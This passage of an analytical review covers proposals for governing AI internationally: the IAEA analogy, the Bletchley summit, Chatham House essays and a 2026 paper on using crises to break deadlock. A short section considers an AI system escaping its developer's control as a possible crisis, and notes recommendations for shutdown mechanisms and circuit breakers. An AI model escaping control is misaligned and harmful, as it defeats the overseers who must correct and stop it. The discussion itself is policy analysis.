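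The mistake matters because he told governments to consider what they would lose if AI stopped improving, but not what would happen if it improved much faster than they expected. His rule against counting on future breakthroughs is sensible for a ministry buying software, but a government that used it to prepare for risks would have been badly surprised by 2026.

Most of what he wrote about data, racing and ethics still holds, because it never depended on AI being weak. A leaked medical record does the same damage however capable the system that learned from it. A government that skips safety checks to keep up with a rival takes a larger risk when the technology is more powerful, and a secretive organisation is more worrying when its system is very capable. His claim that data must closely match the task no longer holds up well, since general models now do many jobs for which nobody collected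 special data.

He restated the argument in *AI isn't falling into the wrong hands*, published in The Independent after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and warned of the dangers of AI. He asked whether technology executives had a hidden motive for predicting disaster, since the only protection they offered was more of their own AI. That is a fair question about the executives, but it does not apply to Hinton, who had just given up his job, and the predictions could be right whatever the executives' motives.

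### An atomic agency for AI

The warnings soon led to a proposal for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects civil sites to make sure that nobody diverts material to weapons. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI suggested a similar body for AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also backed an agency on the IAEA's model.

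Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, rejected the idea on 28 June. Yasmin Afina had written on military AI for the institute, and Patricia Lewis ran its International Security Programme. They gave several reasons:

- **Evidence:** Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do, and fear of nuclear war was a main reason for creating the IAEA. There was "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed an existential risk.
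- **Distraction:** talk of catastrophe drew attention away from harms that AI was already doing, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.
- **Materials:** a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software.
- **Spread:** states keep nuclear weapons to themselves, while companies design AI for everyone to use. Open-source AI, which anyone can copy, is harder still to contain.

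They also warned that trying to control AI too quickly could do harm. They preferred a regulator, like the US Food and Drug Administration, that would let developers release products in stages after audits and risk assessments. Internationally, they wanted a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments. It could be a new agency or part of an existing one such as the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises the world's radio rules.

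Afina and Lewis's best point is the one about materials, but it applies to using AI more than to making it. Training the most powerful models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can produce. Afina and Lewis mention the supercomputers but then turn to how widely people use the models, whereas OpenAI's proposal was about the few most advanced projects.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat chips as the equivalent of uranium, something physical that governments can count and control. The comparison has limits, as one of those works acknowledges. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to find, and anyone who steals a trained model's file can copy it. Smuggling is already a problem. US prosecutors have charged several people with illegally sending Nvidia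 chips to China.

Hatz answers critics who make the same case as Afina and Lewis, but does not discuss those two. These critics assume that anyone who compares AI with nuclear weapons wants to copy nuclear institutions, but Hatz found that researchers also use the comparison in other ways. Some borrow ideas such as deterrence to analyse rivalry between states. Others look for mistakes to avoid. In 1946, for example, the US proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a scheme to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that locks in one country's lead could fail for the same reason. The plan's history also shows that governments will sometimes consider radical ideas after a shock.

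Her review mostly supports Afina and Lewis on the narrow question of an "IAEA for AI". Most of the studies that discuss the idea stress its limits, and many advise against copying any single institution. But Afina and Lewis also said that models from outside the nuclear field offered better inspiration, and the regulation of nuclear power is a counterexample. Operators have to show that they can keep risks below a set level before they go ahead, which is close to what Afina and Lewis wanted for AI products. Chatham House authors later used the Chernobyl disaster as a precedent.

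The review also weakens their point about evidence. Scientists understood that an atomic bomb was possible several years before anyone built one, and the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret to prevent a catastrophe. He too had no Hiroshima to cite as evidence. The episode shows that waiting for proof can mean waiting too long, but it doesn't show that early control works, because his efforts had limited success at most. Hatz's conclusion that the comparison is useful also needs some caution. She included only works that drew lessons from nuclear history, so most of their authors already thought that history was instructive.

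### The Bletchley Park summit

Four months later, Chatham House took the most extreme risks more seriously in *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), published on 26 October, six days before the summit. The paper reported the doubts of those who thought such risks vague or a distraction, but called the attempt to bring powerful AI under global governance positive. It was also less dismissive of existing models of governance. It noted that some people thought an IAEA for AI would be hard to run, and described another option based on civil aviation, in which a small group of countries would agree minimum standards and restrict trade in AI with countries outside the group.

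Chatham House did not expect the summit to produce international regulation. The summit would be a success if governments reached a shared understanding of the main risks, found ways to fill the gaps in their knowledge, and began a process that gave a proper voice to the Global South and other states with little AI of their own. Another country's offer to host the next meeting would be a good sign. The new British AI Safety Institute might eventually lead to something like the IPCC.

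Much of this happened. The US, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley recognising that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. South Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024, France the one in February 2025, and India, the first host in the Global South, the one in February 2026. The Bletchley meeting also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, led by Yoshua Bengio with staff from the British institute. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and is the closest result to the IPCC for AI that Chatham House had in mind.

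The shared understanding weakened even as the meetings continued. Britain and the US refused to sign the final statement in Paris. That same month, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security.

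## Proposals for governing AI across borders, 2024 to 2026

By the spring of 2024 governments were meeting regularly to discuss AI, but no single international body was responsible for making it safer. In June Krasodomski and colleagues published a collection of essays with several ideas for what to build. Chatham House had asked its network of experts in 2023 for their big questions about AI, and it planned the collection as the first in a series. The nine essays mentioned in the subtitle include Krasodomski's introduction.

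In that introduction, Krasodomski wrote that "headline-grabbing warnings" of existential risk had "somewhat faded". He cited nothing for this and did not say that the risk itself had gone away. He complained that democracies had gone back to writing rules for other people's technology and might leave authoritarian states to build their own AI. Most of the essays share his interest in who builds AI and whom it serves.

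### A laboratory, a treaty and a public company

Elliot Jones considers a "CERN for AI". CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, opened in 1954 so that European countries could share machines that none could afford alone. It now has 23 member states, each with one vote on its council. An equivalent for AI would have its own data centres and study AI safety rather than compete to build the strongest models. Companies would give it privileged access to their models and training data, so its researchers could compare models from several firms. It would also make things that companies have little reason to pay for, such as reliability tests and auditing tools for models.

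Physicists go to CERN because the collider is there, but the most powerful AI models would stay with the companies. The new laboratory would depend on those companies for information and might learn about problems late. Some safety research may go better inside the firms, next to the people who build the models. The firms also have a reason to refuse access, because testing a model properly can mean copying it, and copies can leak. Jones adds that most of the leading laboratories are in the US and China, which are far less willing to cooperate than European countries were after 1945. He thinks the idea is credible for some kinds of safety research but admits that it may prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary".

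Thomas Schneider's proposal was further along. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, had adopted its AI treaty on 17 May 2024, weeks before the essays came out. Schneider chaired the committee that negotiated the treaty, so he knows the subject well but is not neutral.

He explains the treaty by comparing AI to engines. Countries have separate rules for cars, aircraft, drivers and fuel rather than a single "engine law", and they agree closely on some of these rules, such as those for air traffic, but much less on others, such as those for local road traffic. The treaty likewise lets each country work out the detail through its own laws and institutions. Governments that join must deal with the risks that AI poses to democracy, the rule of law and existing human rights, whether the AI belongs to a public body or a company, but the treaty creates no new rights.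 They report periodically on what they have done. Any country that upholds the same principles can join, and ten from outside Europe took part in the negotiations, including the US, Japan and Mexico.

This flexibility made the treaty weaker than some European governments and campaigners wanted. They had sought firmer rules for private companies in important countries outside Europe, but Schneider says they had to accept that Europe's system, with its human rights court in Strasbourg, could not be exported to the rest of the world. More countries would sign a looser treaty. The only check on compliance that he describes is the reporting, so a government that does the minimum has little to fear. China was not among the ten and is unlikely to join a treaty for states that share a commitment to democracy.

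Brandon Jackson's "British AI Corporation" would be a national body, although the collection's summary suggests other countries could copy it. Jackson cites polls in which only 18 per cent of British people trusted technology companies to develop AI responsibly, and 14 per cent trusted the government to regulate it. His model is the BBC, founded in 1922 when radio was new and many people distrusted it. The early BBC took a share of the price of every radio set, so it had to make programmes people wanted. The new corporation would have a public charter and would earn most of its money from people using its products. It would pay museums and other cultural bodies for their data instead of taking it from the internet, and it could switch off a function that made life less fair.

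Jackson asks for about £250 million to start with, which he calculates would pay 500 people £100,000 a year for five years. That leaves nothing for computers, and he expects the corporation to get preferential access to public supercomputers instead. Competition is a larger problem. The early BBC was the only licensed broadcaster in the country, while a British AI Corporation would have to win users from some of the richest companies in the world, and its charter would steer it away from the most profitable products. If it failed, it would need the state funding that Jackson wants it to avoid.

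### Open source, languages and colonialism

Three of the other essays deal with the concentration of AI in a few companies and two countries. Alek Tarkowski wants governments to protect open-source AI. He points to BLOOM, a language model covering 46 languages that more than 1,000 researchers built together and released in 2022. He thinks the concentration of power is one of the main risks of AI, and that companies use talk of other dangers to justify keeping their models closed. Holland Michel had voiced a similar suspicion about motives. Tarkowski calls most of the fears about those other dangers "uncertain, extrapolated and exaggerated", but he does not examine them one by one.

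Kathleen Siminyu gives the most concrete evidence. Lelapa AI, a South African laboratory, tested the early 2023 version of ChatGPT on translation involving Zulu, and ChatGPT scored zero on a standard measure that compares machine translations with human ones. Models from teams that specialised in African languages did much better. The result shows how badly English-speaking companies served Zulu speakers at the time, but it is too old to show how current models perform. Her other examples depend less on the state of the technology. In 2021 more than 350 volunteers from the African AI community looked for drugs against leishmaniasis, a disease of poor countries that had attracted little research money, and found several promising enough for a specialist organisation to evaluate.

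Arthur Gwagwa argues that American systems favour the individual, Chinese systems favour social control, and neither suits African societies that put more weight on the community. He also calls the EU's approach paternalistic, because African countries may have to follow the AI Act to sell to Europe whether or not they like its values. He would prefer Europe and the Global South to work out common principles together. His criticism of how countries make rules is fair, but he does not say which rules would be different. He also writes about African values as if the whole continent shared them.

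The three authors want slightly different things. Both Siminyu and Tarkowski praise Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that collects recordings of its language. Tarkowski cites it as a success for open-source technology, but Siminyu admires its licence, which restricts who may use the data so that foreign companies cannot sell the language back to its speakers. If a community opens its data to everyone, Google can use it too. Tarkowski recognises this problem and wants content owners to be able to keep their work out of AI training, but that makes the data less open.

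### The argument for preparing for a crisis

In 2025 Krasodomski chaired a public discussion of the state of AI. According to Chatham House's transcript, he opened it by saying that the "frenzy" around AI had reached a new high in Britain, where investments worth billions had been announced during President Trump's state visit. The same year, the Digital Society team was interviewing crisis experts for a paper that was much gloomier about international cooperation than the 2024 essays. The paper was published in March 2026 with funding from the Ford Foundation.

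Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that binding international agreement on the most advanced AI is close to impossible for now. The US can regulate its companies at home, so it has no incentive to restrain them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would show outsiders its models and how its companies train them. Each country hopes for AI powerful enough to give it an advantage the other could not match.

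Middle powers, which might have pushed for stricter rules, are more worried about losing access to the technology. Britain promised to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment. The UN set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, and Wilkinson and colleagues credit the UN for the effort. But the UN cannot overrule its members, has had to cut spending, and tends to agree only on what the least willing country will accept because it seeks consensus.

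Governments also know much less than the companies. Industry estimates put the big cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion for 2026, while the EU set aside €1 billion to implement its AI Act. Regulators don't have to match that spending, but they need enough staff and computers to test the companies' models, and most have too few of both.

Wilkinson and colleagues think that a crisis could break this deadlock. A sudden, visible disaster makes inaction more damaging than cooperation and briefly weakens those who would normally block a decision. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to nuclear safety conventions that the Cold War had held up. But governments in a crisis mostly use the institutions and plans they already have, so they need to prepare beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues say clearly that crises are not desirable and call this approach "second-best".

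### Three crises

The paper studies three earlier crises, which the authors picked because they differed in scale and in how governments responded.

In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at once. Central banks and finance ministries already had the powers and the expertise to act. Governments made the G20 their main forum for economic cooperation, created the Financial Stability Board out of an older body, and agreed the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them.

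WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks files so that attackers can demand payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted over a third of NHS trusts, costing the health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. An independent researcher stopped the spread by buying an internet address. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks.

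COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. Governments mostly acted alone, competed for vaccines and argued over the virus's origin. The World Health Organization could not make them cooperate, and the pandemic agreement that followed is weak on vaccine sharing and funding.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the harm is undeniable, affects all the major powers alike, and occurs in a field with trusted experts and working institutions. This is sensible, but three cases cannot prove it. The financial crisis had all these features and COVID-19 lacked most of them, so nobody can tell which ones mattered. Only the financial crisis clearly produced the kind of international change they hope for, and even Basel III is a standard that countries write into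 their own laws, not a treaty. WannaCry is weak support because, by their own account, it produced "minimal international governance", and the UN norms for cyberspace that they link to it date back to 2015, two years before the attack.

The paper also does not account for agreements reached without a disaster, including one in its own recommendations. American officials had drafted limits on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, years before governments adopted them as the Kigali Amendment in 2016, and the authors mention no crisis that persuaded governments to agree. Another example is Schneider's treaty, a loose but binding agreement that the US helped to negotiate. The authors do admit that disasters may not lead to adequate agreements, since years of climate damage have produced only promises that fall short of what is needed.

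Loss of control, which they list among the possible AI crises, also seems unlikely to meet their conditions. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, people would probably blame one company and one country, and experts might disagree for months about what had gone wrong. That would be more like COVID-19 than the failure of the banks. If the loss of control were permanent, there might be no chance to negotiate afterwards. The plan suits disasters that people can survive and repair, such as an AI failure that freezes financial markets.

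### What to prepare

The recommendations do not depend on the theory about crises, and most would be useful even if no crisis came:

- Diplomats should draft treaties in advance, in sections that governments can combine to suit the emergency, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks.
- AI safety institutes should have a formal role in a crisis, and governments should have emergency powers that start under conditions set beforehand and remain open to scrutiny by the courts.
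- Developers should build in ways to shut a model down, as well as "circuit breakers" that stop it from producing certain dangerous outputs.
- Governments should set up emergency lines to each other, like the one between Moscow and Washington after the Cuban missile crisis.
- Companies should tell governments more about what their models can do and how they fail.

Countries such as Canada, India, Singapore and the UK have a particular role in governing AI across borders because they can offer neutral places to negotiate, they hold deciding votes in international bodies, and some control a vital part of the AI supply chain.

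Wilkinson and colleagues think the existing network of safety institutes is a better place to start than the proposed CERN for AI. They want its members to form teams that can respond quickly to an emergency, beginning with countries that already share intelligence. This is realistic, but it would exclude China from the teams, even though a crisis might well start there. To make up for this, they rely on meetings between Chinese and Western scientists and on diplomatic back-channels.

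Some of these steps need the same cooperation that the paper says is blocked. The paper's answer is that drafting a treaty commits nobody to signing it, so governments have less reason to refuse. That argument works for diplomats but is less convincing for companies, which would have to share information that their competitors would like to see.

Two events in November 2026 give an early test of the argument. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not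 sign. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

The Paris Call fits the paper's account well. Middle powers and some companies agreed on something modest, and the two main powers stayed away. The most useful promise, to share alerts, is close to one of the paper's recommendations. Guterres's appeal is a harder test of that account because he wants governments to act before a disaster. If they meet his deadline with rules that bind the US and China, Wilkinson and colleagues will have been too pessimistic.

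### The autumn of 2026

The institute's events and magazine had meanwhile turned to the question of who controls AI. In April it held a panel, Chatham House's *AI and National Security* (2026), prompted by the US government's decision to label Anthropic a national security threat, a term the government had previously kept for foreign adversaries. In September the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who had published a book on Google DeepMind, said in an interview, Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), that regulation was urgently needed. He expected Europe would have to follow America's lead. Chatham House's *How AI could change the world* (2026) asked six experts whether other countries should even try to compete with the US and China. An episode of the institute's podcast, Maddox's *Artificial Intelligence, Real Fears* (2026), also took up the growing fears about AI, with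 a subtitle on whether it is time to slow down.

That month Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, responded to a warning from Anthropic. He wanted people to take it seriously without letting it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. The warning was most likely an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 12 September. Amodei called for a slower pace in AI, which he said would eventually require cooperation with China. He also proposed measures against China that would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

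The quotation shows why Krasodomski was cautious, although Global Times, as a Chinese state newspaper, was bound to object. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser similarly argued that China was unlikely to negotiate with people who called it a "grave danger". Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind, which is a good reason to examine its proposals about China separately from its warning.

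In December, Krasodomski (2026) went further in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, treating loss of control as something for governments to prevent. He proposed that Britain use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against it, which he said would need both the US and China. Nine months earlier, he and his co-authors had named the G20 among the bodies that had made no substantial progress on AI, and had argued that the US and China would probably not accept binding limits until a crisis forced them to. The G20 became important in 2008 only after the banks had failed, but Krasodomski wants it to act before anything comparable happens with AI. Both countries are members of the G20, whereas they did not both join the Paris Call.
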